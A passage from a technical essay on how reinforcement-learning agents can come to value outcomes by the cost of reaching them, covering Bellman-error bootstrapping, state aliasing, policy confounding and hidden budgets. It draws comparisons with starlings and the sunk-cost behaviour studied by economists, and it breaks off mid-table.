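Some learning methods also adjust the value estimate of the later state. The Bellman error of a state is the difference between its estimate and the target r + γV(s′). Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the target as fixed and moves only V(s) towards it. A method that minimises the squared Bellman error directly can change both V(s) and V(s′). If V(s) is 0, V(s′) is 1 and the step has no reward or penalty, such a method raises V(s) and lowers V(s′).

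This makes no difference in the end if the agent fully observes its world and can store a separate estimate for every state. The correct values have zero Bellman error everywhere, so the pull on the later state disappears. The pull becomes permanent when the agent can't distinguish some states and no set of estimates brings every error to zero. Patterson and colleagues call this backwards bootstrapping.

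They illustrate it with four states. State A₁ leads to B, which ends with a reward of 1. State A₂ leads to C, which ends with a reward of 0. The agent can distinguish B from C but not A₁ from A₂, so it must give both A states the same estimate, which by symmetry is ½. Temporal-difference learning gives B and C their correct values of 1 and 0, but minimising the Bellman error gives them ¾ and ¼.

This happens because the method minimizes the sum of the squared errors of all four states. With the correct values for B and C, the two A states each have an error of ½, so the sum is ½. If B's value moves to ¾ and C's to ¼, all four states have an error of ¼, and the sum falls to ¼. The method therefore introduces errors at B and C to reduce the errors at A₁ and A₂.

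The example also shows why a low Bellman error is weak evidence that an agent values its options correctly. The solution with half the total squared error is less accurate for B and C and just as wrong for the A states. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves more generally that a lower Bellman error for every state and action doesn't guarantee a more accurate value for any of them.

In the corridors, backwards bootstrapping makes the red door look worse. Suppose squares 8 to 2 of the long corridor look identical, so that they share one estimate L, while square 1 looks different because the door is visible from there. With γ at 0.9 and the usual step penalty, the method minimises:

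6(−0.1 + 0.9L − L)² + (−0.1 + 0.9V(square 1) − L)² + (0.9 − V(square 1))²

The first term covers the six moves from one identical square to the next. It lowers L because each move has a step cost and leads to a square that looks the same to the agent. A lower L in turn lowers the estimate for square 1. The minimum is at L = 0.54 and V(square 1) = 0.82. In the short corridor the agent can tell the squares apart, so square 1 keeps its true value of 0.9. The agent undervalues red by about 0.08 because of the corridor behind it.

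This source of bias is probably rare in practice. To minimise the Bellman error properly, an agent needs two independent samples of what follows the same state, which it usually can't get without a simulator. Patterson and colleagues also compared the solutions in a line of 19 states, averaging over one million random combinations of policies and state descriptions. They found no advantage for the Bellman-error solution, so designers have little reason to accept the distortion.

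### When the agent can't tell states apart

Ordinary temporal-difference learning is also vulnerable to aliasing, in a different way. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example based on a classic problem with a tiger. An agent stands outside one of two labelled doors. The left door leads to a treasure and the right one to a tiger. The agent can enter or switch to the other door. Once inside, it stays there forever, earning 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger's room. Both rooms are dark, so they look the same from inside, and the agent remembers only its latest observation. Episodes can also begin inside either room.

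If an agent always enters the door in front of it and γ is 0.9, averaging full returns gives the correct values of 9 outside the treasure room and 0 outside the tiger's room. The dark observation is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. With one-step bootstrapping, however, both doors get a value of 4.5, because both lead to the dark observation and so have the same update target, 0.9 × 5.

The agent can see which door it is facing, which is all it needs to act well. Its estimates are wrong because it learns each door's value from a later state that it can't identify. The two histories it has experienced had very different returns, but bootstrapping discards the difference.

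Summing rewards over several steps before bootstrapping restores some of the difference. The first and last rows of this table use the values that Lambrechts and colleagues derive, and the others extend the same calculation.

| Steps before bootstrapping | Outside the treasure room | Outside the tiger's room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 6.05 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 8.39 | 0.61 |
| Full return | 9 | 0 |

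In the tiger example, aliasing hides a difference between two doors. It can also create a difference between doors that are equally good, as the red and blue doors are.

Suppose the long corridor is red and the short one is blue, and the agent can't distinguish the squares within a corridor, so it has one value estimate for each color. With γ at 1, temporal-difference learning settles where the corrections over a whole walk add up to zero. In the long corridor, the first seven steps each lead from red to red and give a correction of −0.1, and the last step gives 0.9 − V(red), so V(red) is 0.2. In the short corridor, the first step gives −0.1 and the last gives 0.9 − V(blue), so V(blue) is 0.8.

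These are the returns of the complete walks. In the test room, where opening either door is worth 0.9, the agent chooses by colour and prefers blue by 0.6. Because of aliasing, the agent has subtracted the whole cost of the corridor from the value of the door, although every update was ordinary. Its valuation depends on history, but in the opposite direction to the starlings' preference.

Full returns reduce this error but don't remove it. Each red square now contributes the return that followed it, from 0.2 at the entrance to 0.9 at the last square. The average is 0.55 for red and 0.85 for blue, so the agent prefers blue by 0.3. Full returns were enough in the tiger example because the agent could tell the two doors apart. Here, the square in front of the door shares its estimate with the rest of the corridor.

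Aliasing doesn't always favour the shorter path, since the shared estimate can include anything else the agent fails to distinguish. If red squares also appeared elsewhere with large rewards, red would look better than it is. The agent may also be unable to observe its remaining budget, and its own policy can create misleading correlations between what it observes and the rewards it receives. But if the estimate mixes in only the corridor itself, a step penalty makes the end of the longer corridor look worse.

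### Better-informed critics, memory and longer returns

Many agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values used to improve the actor. The critic is used only during training, so in a simulator the trainer can give it the full state even if the actor receives only limited observations.

Lambrechts and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a linear critic's estimates. When the critic sees only what the actor sees, the bound includes a term for aliasing, which grows with the difference between what the agent could infer about the true state from its whole history and what it can infer from the information it has kept. This term shrinks if the critic adds up more rewards before bootstrapping, and it disappears if the critic sees the full state.

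Such a critic would value the last square at 0.9 in both corridors, however similar the actor's observations of the two squares were. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the actor still can't distinguish the squares. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that one source of error can increase, because the critic's detailed value estimates may be harder to fit to an actor that lacks the information behind them.

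Memory could also remedy this, because an agent that counts its steps could distinguish all the squares of the red corridor and so learn the correct value of 0.9 for the last one. But the network has to learn to use its memory, and an August 2026 analysis shows that it may not.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. An agent tries to keep a moving quantity near zero and is penalized both for deviations and for the effort of correcting them. A second quantity, which the agent can't see, keeps disturbing the first. The agent's policy is a single number, the gain, which sets how strongly it corrects a given deviation.

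The best policy of this kind has a gain of 1.65, and its cost is 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. But the expected updates of an actor and critic that bootstrap after one step settle at a gain of 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best gain. In all six runs that started at the best gain, the learner moved away from it, reaching an average gain of 4.82 after 1.2 million steps.

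The problem comes from the critic. The hidden quantity keeps restoring the deviations that the agent corrects, so large deviations seem to last. Because the critic doesn't observe that quantity, it can't attribute the persistence to it, and it overestimates how quickly costs rise with the size of the deviation. It estimates this curvature at 16.7, when the true figure is 1.11. The actor then corrects deviations too strongly. When the critic receives the full state as input, learning stays at the best gain.

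Longer returns also solve most of the problem. They depend on a setting λ, which determines how far ahead the learner looks, on average, before it relies on the critic. The extra cost stays at about a third until λ reaches 0.95, then falls to around 1% between 0.98 and 0.99. The hidden disturbance lasts for about 20 steps, and the extra cost halves when the learner looks about 59 steps ahead. No setting is safe for every task, because a longer disturbance requires the learner to look further ahead.

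Gözel tested this with PPO, a standard deep-learning algorithm, in five runs of ten million steps per setting. Some agents received only the current observation, while others received the last 32, enough to estimate the hidden quantity. The best possible cost without memory is 0.220.

| Agent | Median cost, λ = 0.9 | Median cost, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.318 | 0.234 |
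| Last 32 observations | 0.317 | 0.227 |

The extra observations made almost no difference, although they contained the missing information. This doesn't show that memory is useless in general. Gözel limits the claim to the experiments reported, and in an earlier implementation, agents with 32 observations reached the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 after shorter training.

The result matters for the two corridors because it shows that bootstrapping from aliased states can do more damage than the missing information itself. It doesn't test history-dependent valuation, since the agents never chose between outcomes they had reached at different cost. The agents did spend too much effort, even though their reward function penalised it, but this came from an error about future costs.

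### Similar states in a neural network

Deep reinforcement-learning agents rarely treat two states as exactly the same. Their neural networks turn each observation into internal features and estimate values from those features. If two states have similar features, updating the value estimate for one also changes the estimate for the other. This partial aliasing can affect even an agent whose observations contain all the information it needs.

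*Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states, in which the agent gets a reward only if it chooses the first action in the first state and the second action in the second. If it has to behave identically in both, its best policy is to choose at random, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

They also looked for such confusion in a network learning to balance a pendulum. Early in training, the network gave similar features to states that required quite different actions, but once fully trained, it separated them much better. If the same holds for squares in a corridor, leakage between them should be strongest early in training and fade as the network learns to distinguish them. It could last longer where telling them apart benefits the agent little.

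*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where leakage reinforces itself in deep Q-learning. The network estimates a value for each action and bootstraps from the highest estimate in the next state. When an action earns a positive reward, the update raises that action's estimate. Because consecutive states look similar, the update also raises the estimate for the same action in the next state. That action is then more likely to have the highest estimate there, so the next target rises too.

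If the agent keeps replaying one step with reward r, the loop moves the estimate toward a limit of r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ of 0.9, that limit is 10, even if the agent can earn the reward only once.

As evidence, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game *Alien* and counted how often the best action in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. The count was consistently high in samples of 32 steps. The game has 18 possible actions, so we would expect about two matches per sample if the two actions were unrelated. However, repeating an action is often correct in a game where the player moves through a maze, so the count doesn't by itself prove that the estimates were inflated.

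Chen and colleagues limit their argument to positive rewards, but we can work out what a penalty should do. A penalty lowers the estimate for moving forward on one square and, through the shared features, on the next square too. Unlike a reward, it doesn't create a self-reinforcing loop, because once the estimate for moving forward drops below that of another action, the agent bootstraps from the other action instead. But the shared features still carry the penalty's effect from an earlier state to a later one, which ordinary temporal-difference updates rule out.

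A rough model gives its size. Suppose that 10% of the estimate for the last square comes from the average value of its corridor, and the other 90% from its own returns. The long corridor averages 0.55 and the short one 0.85, so the estimates are:

Red: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.865

Blue: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.895

The agent prefers blue by 0.03, about a third of one step's penalty. A real network could mix the squares in a more complicated way, and the size of the effect would depend on how similar the squares look.

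The preference reverses if each step earns a net reward. Suppose the trainer adds a reward of 0.2 for each step forward, so that every step earns a net 0.1. The last square is worth 1.1 in both corridors, but the earlier squares are worth more because the agent has more rewards left to collect. With the same 10% leak, the estimates are 1.135 for red and 1.105 for blue. The agent now prefers the door at the end of the longer corridor because the steps to it earned a net reward, not because they carried a net penalty.

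## When the price paid is evidence about the prize

Most of the learning errors described so far make the door at the end of the long corridor look worse, but an agent's own choices can make it look better. An agent that loses reward with every step will walk a long way only when it expects a large prize, so its long walks usually end in large prizes. If its network learns this correlation, it may judge the prize by the length of the route, even when the prize is small.

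### A prize announced in advance

Suppose a signal at the start of each episode shows whether the prize behind a door is worth 2 or 0.5, with both values equally likely. The corridor to the door has 8 steps and a total penalty of 0.8, and the agent can stay outside without penalty. Entering is worth 1.2 after the high signal and −0.3 after the low one, so a trained agent enters only after the high signal.

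From then on, the agent finds a prize of 2 every time it reaches the door. A value estimate based on location alone settles at 2, which is correct on every visit. Suppose an experimenter then gives the low signal and places the agent at the door. The prize is worth 0.5, but the estimate is still 2. If the agent could leave for a reward of 1, it would stay and get 0.5 less.

The step penalty is responsible for this error, because it makes the agent selective:

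| Penalty per step | Cost of the corridor | When the agent enters | Average prize it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | After either signal | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | After the high signal only | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | Never | None |

The prizes are the same in every row, but doubling the penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the location-based estimate from 1.25 to 2.

The same selection can produce a preference between two doors. Suppose the prize behind each door is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the agent learns its size before deciding whether to enter. Reaching the red door means walking a long corridor, which subtracts 0.8 from the agent's reward, so the agent goes only for prizes above 0.8 and finds 1.4 on average. The corridor to the blue door is shorter and subtracts only 0.2, so the average prize found there is 1.1. If the agent later has to choose a door without being told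 the prize sizes, an estimate based on colour will be 0.3 higher for red, although the prizes behind the two doors are equally good on average.

This effect is derived, and nobody seems to have measured it in a trained agent. It is in the same direction as the starlings' preference and requires only ordinary value learning, whereas La Camera and Richmond's rule adds an extra term.

This explanation doesn't account for the starling experiment, because the birds never got better food for harder work. They would have needed to acquire the association beforehand, through experience or evolution. Selection should also apply equally to waiting and flying, since both are reasons to skip a small prize, but the starlings responded only to flying. The two-corridor test also rules out this cause, since its doors always give the same reward.

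In the example with the signal, the error also depends on the agent's location, so an agent that an experimenter places at the door overvalues the prize as much as one that walked there. If the network instead used the number of steps the agent had taken as the stand-in, the valuation would depend on the agent's own history.

### Habits that work only on the usual path

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, named this kind of problem policy confounding. It is a correlation between observations and rewards that exists only because the agent keeps following its own policy. Their formal definition starts from the information that an agent's network keeps about its state s, which they write as Φ(s). The policy π confounds this representation if, for some action a:

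R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward for the action when the agent has arrived by following its policy. On the right, "do", a symbol from the study of causation, means setting the kept information by hand and considering every state that matches it, including states the policy never visits. In the signalled-prize example, the network keeps only the location, so the left side is 2, while the right side can be 2 or 0.5. The definition also covers predictions about the next state.

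In the tiger problem, the agent lacked the information it needed. Here it has the information, or could remember it, but doesn't need to use it because of how it behaves.

Suau and colleagues' main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to travel to the right and choose the goal of the same colour. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

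Once an agent has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can pick the correct goal from its location alone. The researchers then tested agents in a version where ice in the middle made them slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

To check the cause, Suau and colleagues switched the signal in the network's input and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it changed the probabilities a great deal near the goals. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, but the effect at the starting position had grown. The network had therefore learned to use the signal near the goals and later stopped using it there.

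They built two other environments:

- In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Its observations don't show whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so being close to the door means that it has already collected it. When testing began near the door, PPO agents did badly because they behaved as if they had the key.
- In Diversion, the agent's current observation gives both its row and its column. The best path stays in the top row, so the network learns to ignore the row. A diversion that forces the agent into the bottom row then causes it to fail, even though it can see everything it needs.

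Key2Door is the closest of the three to the signalled prize. Opening the door is valuable only after the agent has collected the key, but a network that uses location alone gives it the same value without the key. However, the experiment measured failure at the task, and the agents never chose between an outcome that took more steps or compute to reach and one that took less. In the T-Maze, the routes to the two goals were also equally long. These results show that a network can discard information that its own behaviour has made redundant, but not that it uses the steps or compute spent in place of that information.

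Cost could be the replacement, though. Suau and colleagues also describe a grid where the agent observes its location and the time step, an example they analysed without training an agent. If the agent always follows the same path, the time step alone is enough to predict its rewards and choose its actions. An agent with a cost for every step could therefore come to rely on a running total of its step costs.

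### What weakens the habit

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all expose the agent to more varied paths. PPO learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced. In all three environments, its performance on the altered version rose at first and then fell as it settled on one path. DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, learns from a store of past experience that includes episodes from earlier, less settled policies, and it performed optimally in both versions of all three environments. The results were averages over ten runs.

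DQN kept performing well in the T-Maze with ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance fell when it stored only the latest 10,000. With the smaller store, performance recovered when the agent continued to take a random action 10% of the time.

For PPO, the researchers replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but didn't work in Key2Door. A calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why. Even an agent that moves left or right at random in the Key2Door corridor has the key on 83% of its visits to the last square before the door. The corridor's layout produces most of the correlation between being on that square and having the key, so a little randomness can't remove it.

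In the signalled-prize example, occasionally entering after a low signal barely lowers the location-based estimate. If the agent enters after 5% of low signals, the average prize it finds is (2 + 0.05 × 0.5)/1.05, or 1.93. To learn the difference, the network has to start using the signal at the door, which gains it little. With a reward of 1 for leaving, ignoring the signal loses 0.5 on about one visit in 21, or 0.02 per visit on average. If half of the visits followed a low signal, the loss would be 0.25 per visit.

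These environments are small grids that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem, so they don't show how common it is in realistic tasks. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) provides some evidence from Atari games, where a related problem arises if the agent acts with more memory than the learning procedure receives.

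In their toy example, the agent makes two moves. The second earns a reward only if it repeats the first, but the agent sees the same observation before the second move whichever first move it made. An agent with memory always repeats its first move, so every recorded episode earns a reward of 1. A value estimate learned from these episodes without memory assigns a value of 1 to both possible second moves, although one of them would earn no reward.

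In the Atari test, Pan and Schölkopf compared agents that acted on their full history with agents that acted only on as many recent frames as the learning procedure received for context. The two groups' combined scores differed by about 10%. Pan and Schölkopf had deliberately cut that context from 16 steps to 4 and left out the stored memory that normally reduces the problem, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary training.

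### Learning from advantages

*Breaking Habits* examines whether the score an agent learns from affects these habits. PPO belongs to a family of methods that adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to this score. The score can be the action's Q-value or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the state the agent is in.

Suau proves that when the network keeps only part of the state, the advantage can be written as:

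A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̄)

Here p is how often this exact state and action occur among all the cases that look the same to the network, and Q̄ is the average Q-value of the other cases. A rare combination has a large advantage, which shrinks towards zero as the combination becomes more common and p approaches 1.

The paper calculates the effect for the last square in Key2Door, assuming that the network uses only location. The Q-value of moving towards the door is always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages change as the policy improves:

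| Probability of the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, each of the many visits with the key strongly reinforces opening the door, and the few visits without it don't counteract this. With advantages, the common visits have almost no effect and the rare failures have a large one, so training does more to keep the network using the key.

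Suau tested this in the same three environments, with a smaller step penalty of 0.01. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Results were similar with PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, over ten runs each.

But PPO normally uses advantages already, and the PPO agents in the 2023 study still failed. Suau suggests they failed because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the shrinking. When he added this rescaling to the new agents, they did poorly in the altered environments. An agent trained with standard PPO software is therefore likely to form these habits.

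Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, because a large batch is more likely to contain some of the rare cases. Larger batches made little difference in the T-Maze.

The T-Maze results suggest that training on advantages might help partly by keeping behaviour varied, as well as by giving more weight to rare cases. Agents trained on Q-values settled on one path for each colour, while those trained on advantages kept using a variety of equally good paths. When paths vary, the agent's location doesn't reveal the signal, so the network has to remember it.

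For the signalled prize, advantages can correct the policy without correcting the value estimate. Suppose 1% of visits to the door follow a low signal. The average value there is 1.985, so the advantage of taking the prize is 0.015 after a high signal and −1.485 after a low one. The negative advantage can train the policy to look for a way out, but the location-based value remains 1.985, which is far too high after a low signal. If the agent never reaches the door after a low signal, the advantages there are all zero, and it can't learn anything about that case from training.

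Suau's proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values at least partly from the returns it receives. If the Q-values come entirely from a network's estimates, they can contain the same confusion as the value they are compared with. He draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

### An investor who forgets why a project began

Economists have studied a similar inference in people. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) argue that someone with a poor memory can have a good reason to consider past costs.

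In their model, a project needs two payments. The investor first sees an estimate X of what the finished project will be worth and the cost c₁ of starting it. If she starts, she later learns the cost c₂ of finishing and decides whether to pay it. If she remembers X, she should finish whenever c₂ is no more than X, regardless of c₁.

Now suppose she has forgotten X but remembers c₁. She should finish if c₂ is no more than the average value of the projects she would have started at that cost. Since she would have paid a high starting cost only for a promising project, a high c₁ is evidence that X was high.

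For example, suppose a project's value X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, finishing costs 4 on average, and the investor expects to finish everything she starts. If starting costs 2, she starts projects worth at least 6, and their average value is 13. If starting costs 8, she starts only those worth at least 12, and their average value is 16. Once she has forgotten the details, she should pay up to 13 to finish a project that cost 2 to start and up to 16 to finish one that cost 8.

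Baliga and Ely call this greater willingness to finish the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding when they knew it would be unprofitable. They prove that an investor who expects to forget and plans for it also shows the effect, if the starting cost is unrelated to the project's value.

Past costs can have the opposite effect if they are related to future costs. An oil well that was expensive to drill may also be expensive to run, so a high starting cost can be a sign of lower profits. Baliga and Ely call the resulting reluctance to finish the pro-rata effect. It can occur together with the Concorde effect. In their numerical example, the pro-rata effect is stronger when starting costs are low, and the Concorde effect is stronger when they are high.

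If steep corridors tend to lead to poor rooms, an artificial agent that has lost track of the prize should also expect less after a steep climb. Its policy's selection of routes raises the expected prize after a steep climb, but a correlation in the environment can lower it. We therefore can't predict the direction of the bias from the agent's selectivity alone.

### The experiment with business students

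Baliga and Ely tested the model on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12 points and cost 1 or 6 to start and 1 or 10 to finish. These values were equally likely and drawn independently. The students decided whether to start each of 20 projects before returning to finish any of them, which made the details hard to remember.

When the students returned, the screen showed the starting cost and two numbers, one of which was the project's value. A student who saw 12 twice knew the value, but one who saw 7 and 12 had to remember or infer which was correct.

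The starting cost helped students infer the project's value. A project worth 7 that cost 6 to start could at best break even, so a student should not have started it. A student who had paid 6 could therefore infer that the project was worth 12 and that finishing it for 10 was worthwhile. A student who had paid 1 could have started a project of either value. The average value was then 9.5, so finishing for 10 was not worthwhile.

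The table gives the share of students' projects that they finished when finishing cost 10:

| What the student could see | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 12 | 90% | 58% |
| Value either 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

A higher starting cost made the students 33 percentage points less likely to finish when they knew the value, but 9 points more likely when they had to rely on memory. The difference between these effects, about 41 points, is highly significant, but the 9-point rise alone is not.

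The experiment is therefore good evidence that forgetting changes how people use past costs, and weaker evidence that it makes them favour costly projects. If students who had forgotten the value reasoned perfectly, they would have finished none of the projects in the bottom left cell and all of those in the bottom right. Among students who always finished when they knew the value was 12, the shares of projects finished were 32% and 50%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

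The model also doesn't predict the fall from 90% to 58%, since students who knew the value could learn nothing from the starting cost. Baliga and Ely suggest that people carry over a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a large early cost often means a project will run over budget. If so, people can keep using past costs as evidence after the reason to do so is gone, just as the agents in the T-Maze kept relying on their location.

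*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2018) extends this idea to people who tend to procrastinate. In its model, a person may incur a high cost now so that their future self will infer that success is likely and keep working. The paper reports a laboratory experiment whose results are consistent with the model. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is unlikely to use this strategy unless its training rewards it for influencing its own later decisions.

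### Inference or bias

In normal operation, an agent that infers a large prize from a costly route is right. It goes wrong when something breaks the link between them. An experimenter might place it at the door, a person might order it down a corridor it would have refused, or the prizes might shrink after training. (Random assignment of routes during training prevents the link from forming.)

All of these cases are overvaluation by the standard of forward value, because the estimate is 2 and the prize is worth 0.5. But it seems wrong to call an agent biased if it could not have detected that the link was broken. If it never observed the low signal and the door looks the same as always, 2 is the best estimate its experience supports. Calling it biased is much easier to justify if it observed the low signal, could have remembered it, and still valued the door at 2.

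How long the error lasts also matters. If the agent keeps learning and now reaches the door only after low signals, its estimate should fall with each visit, dropping below 1 after 11 visits at a learning rate of 0.1. An agent whose training has ended will repeat the mistake for as long as it is used.

Unexpected changes in cost separate inference from bias more clearly. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) points out that if a cost changes after someone has committed to a project, the change can't be evidence of why they committed. It can still affect what they do, however. In a study by Arkes and Blumer, people who received an unexpected discount after saying they would buy a theatre season ticket went on to attend fewer plays than those who paid full price.

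The same paper describes a 2021 study by Guenzel of companies that bought other companies. When the cost of a purchase rose after the decision to make it, the buyer was less willing to sell the business later. This effect was much smaller if the chief executive who had led the purchase stepped down. Forgetting can't explain either result, so the paper proposes that people also adjust their preferences to justify past decisions.

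We can apply the same test to the signalled prize by adding four steps to the corridor after the agent has entered. The extra cost of 0.4 played no part in the agent's decision to enter, so it gives no information about the prize. An agent that infers correctly will value the door equally with and without the extra steps. If it values the door more after the longer walk, it is wrongly treating the extra cost as evidence of the prize's quality.

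## Limited budgets and the worth of a reward to a depleted agent

A step penalty doesn't change how much a reward is worth, but under a limited budget, a refill can be worth more to an agent that has nearly run out. This can give an agent the same preference as the starlings, but only if it remembers rewards in a particular way.

Suppose an agent starts each corridor with 9 units of energy, each step uses 1 unit, and each door restores 4. The agent's prospects, meaning the value of what it can still do, equal the square root of its remaining energy. The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the first few units add the most value.

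| | Red door (long corridor) | Blue door (short corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy on arrival | 1 | 7 |
| Prospects on arrival | 1 | 2.65 |
| Energy after the refill | 5 | 11 |
| Prospects after the refill | 2.24 | 3.32 |
| Gain from the refill | 1.24 | 0.67 |

The same refill helps the agent almost twice as much at the red door, but the agent ends up better off at the blue door because it used less energy getting there.

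### Storing gains or storing totals

Now suppose the agent keeps one number for each door. If that number is the gain, the agent rates red at 1.24 and blue at 0.67, so it prefers red. If the number is its total prospects after the refill, the same experience leads it to rate red at 2.24 and blue at 3.32, so it prefers blue.

In a fair test, the agent arrives at either door with 5 units. The refill takes it to 9 units and raises its prospects from 2.24 to 3. The gain is 0.76 at both doors, so an agent that prefers either one is making a mistake.

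Ordinary value learning stores the total return, which for the blue door includes the reward the agent can earn with the energy left over from the short corridor. If a standard temporal-difference agent can't observe how much energy it has left, a budget therefore gives it another reason to prefer blue, as aliasing did with step penalties.

State-dependent valuation learning is the hypothesis that animals store something closer to the gain. They remember how much an option improved their condition when they met it, and they choose by that memory. *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004) suggests that an option's value may follow the marginal fitness gain it brought in the past, which is how much it added to the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. The hypothesis could also explain why the starlings' preference followed flying but not waiting,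 if flying drains a bird much faster than sitting still. (An advantage is a stored difference too, but it compares an action with the average for its state.)

The resulting bias can be large. If the blue door refilled 8 units instead of 4, its gain during training would be √15 − √7 = 1.23, still just below red's 1.24. An agent that stored gains would therefore still choose red in a test with 5 units of energy, and would finish with prospects of 3 instead of √13 = 3.61.

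The direction of the preference depends on the shape of the curve. If prospects rose by a constant 0.3 per unit, every refill would bring the same gain of 1.2, so an agent that stored gains would be indifferent. An agent that stored totals would still prefer blue, by 3.3 to 1.5.

Artificial budgets often have sharp limits instead of smooth curves. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a language model can call a search engine a fixed number of times, after which it can still reason and answer. Suppose our agent similarly needs enough energy to reach a further prize. If the prize is 4 steps beyond each door, the agent from the short corridor already has enough energy, but the agent from the long corridor needs the refill, so only red brings a gain. If the prize is 10 steps away, the refill is enough only after the short corridor, so only blue brings a gain.

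A trainer can also make a step penalty behave like a budget by applying a nonlinear function to the total return. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) point out that for many such objectives, no fixed policy based on the ordinary state alone is optimal. They therefore add to the state the agent's "stock", a running total of its rewards so far, adjusted for discounting. They used this method to train one agent that could finish the Atari game *Pong* with a range of scores, depending on the stock they gave it at the start. An agent with such an objective has a good reason to consider past penalties, so doing so is not a bias.

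### When the estimate leaves out the energy level

An agent that stores gains will prefer red in the test only if its estimates leave out its energy level, either because it can't observe that level or because the network doesn't use it. If the estimates depend on energy as well as colour, and the agent has encountered each door at many energy levels, it will have learned that either door brings a gain of 0.76 to an agent with 5 units.

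The standard demonstration of a hidden budget uses time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move loses 1, staying put loses nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent too far from both goals should therefore stay where it is. But if the agent can't observe the remaining time, it has only one value estimate for each square, which mixes cases where there is time to continue with cases where there isn't.

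The squares next to the larger goal settle at 49, which is correct. From squares farther away, the episode continues after two-thirds of moves and ends after the rest, so the estimate settles at:

V(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 × the best neighbouring value) − ⅓

By this formula, squares two, three and four moves from the larger goal are worth about 31, 20 and 12 if we ignore the smaller goal. The square four moves away should be worth zero, because the agent can't reach the goal in three steps. The agent sets off anyway and loses 1 per move. An agent with a separate estimate for each time step learned to head for the nearest goal when it had time to reach it and to stay put otherwise.

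Learning from full returns prevents this leak but doesn't supply the missing information. In another of their examples, the agent earns 1 by jumping into a trap, then loses 1 on every later step. It should jump just before the episode ends, which it can't do if it doesn't know the time.

Pardo and colleagues then gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input in 19 simulated control tasks, most 1,000 steps long. This significantly improved performance and stability, especially without discounting, where learning often broke down in agents that lacked the input. In a pole-balancing task, agents with the input learned that the value of their position fell as time ran out, while agents without it learned a constant value, roughly the average over all the times they had experienced.

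Averaging of this kind could bias a choice between doors, because our agent always reaches red with 1 unit of energy and blue with 7. Each door's average therefore covers only one energy level, and the agent treats a difference in its energy as a difference between the doors. If it had met both doors at every energy level, the averages would be equal.

The time-limit agents never chose between options they had encountered with different amounts of time left, so the study demonstrates the aliasing but doesn't test the preference. According to the study, agents can often manage without a clock because they can infer the time from something else, such as how far a simulated runner has gone. The agent could likewise infer its energy from its position in a corridor during training, but it wouldn't have that clue in the test room.

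Trainers may cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. Such a time limit isn't a real budget, so the agent shouldn't learn that no rewards could follow. Pardo and colleagues handled these cutoffs by continuing to bootstrap from the last state. A standard software interface for training environments, described in *Gymnasium* (2024), now separates these cutoffs from true endings.

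A more recent experiment compares a hidden budget with a visible one in an agent that manages calls to language models. The agent in *SeqRoute* (2026) decides when to use a strong, expensive model, and the researchers removed the remaining budget from its 385 inputs:

| Cost penalty | Strong model used, budget visible | Strong model used, budget hidden | Bankruptcy rate, budget visible | Bankruptcy rate, budget hidden |
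|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 58.5% | 24.3% | 34.1% |
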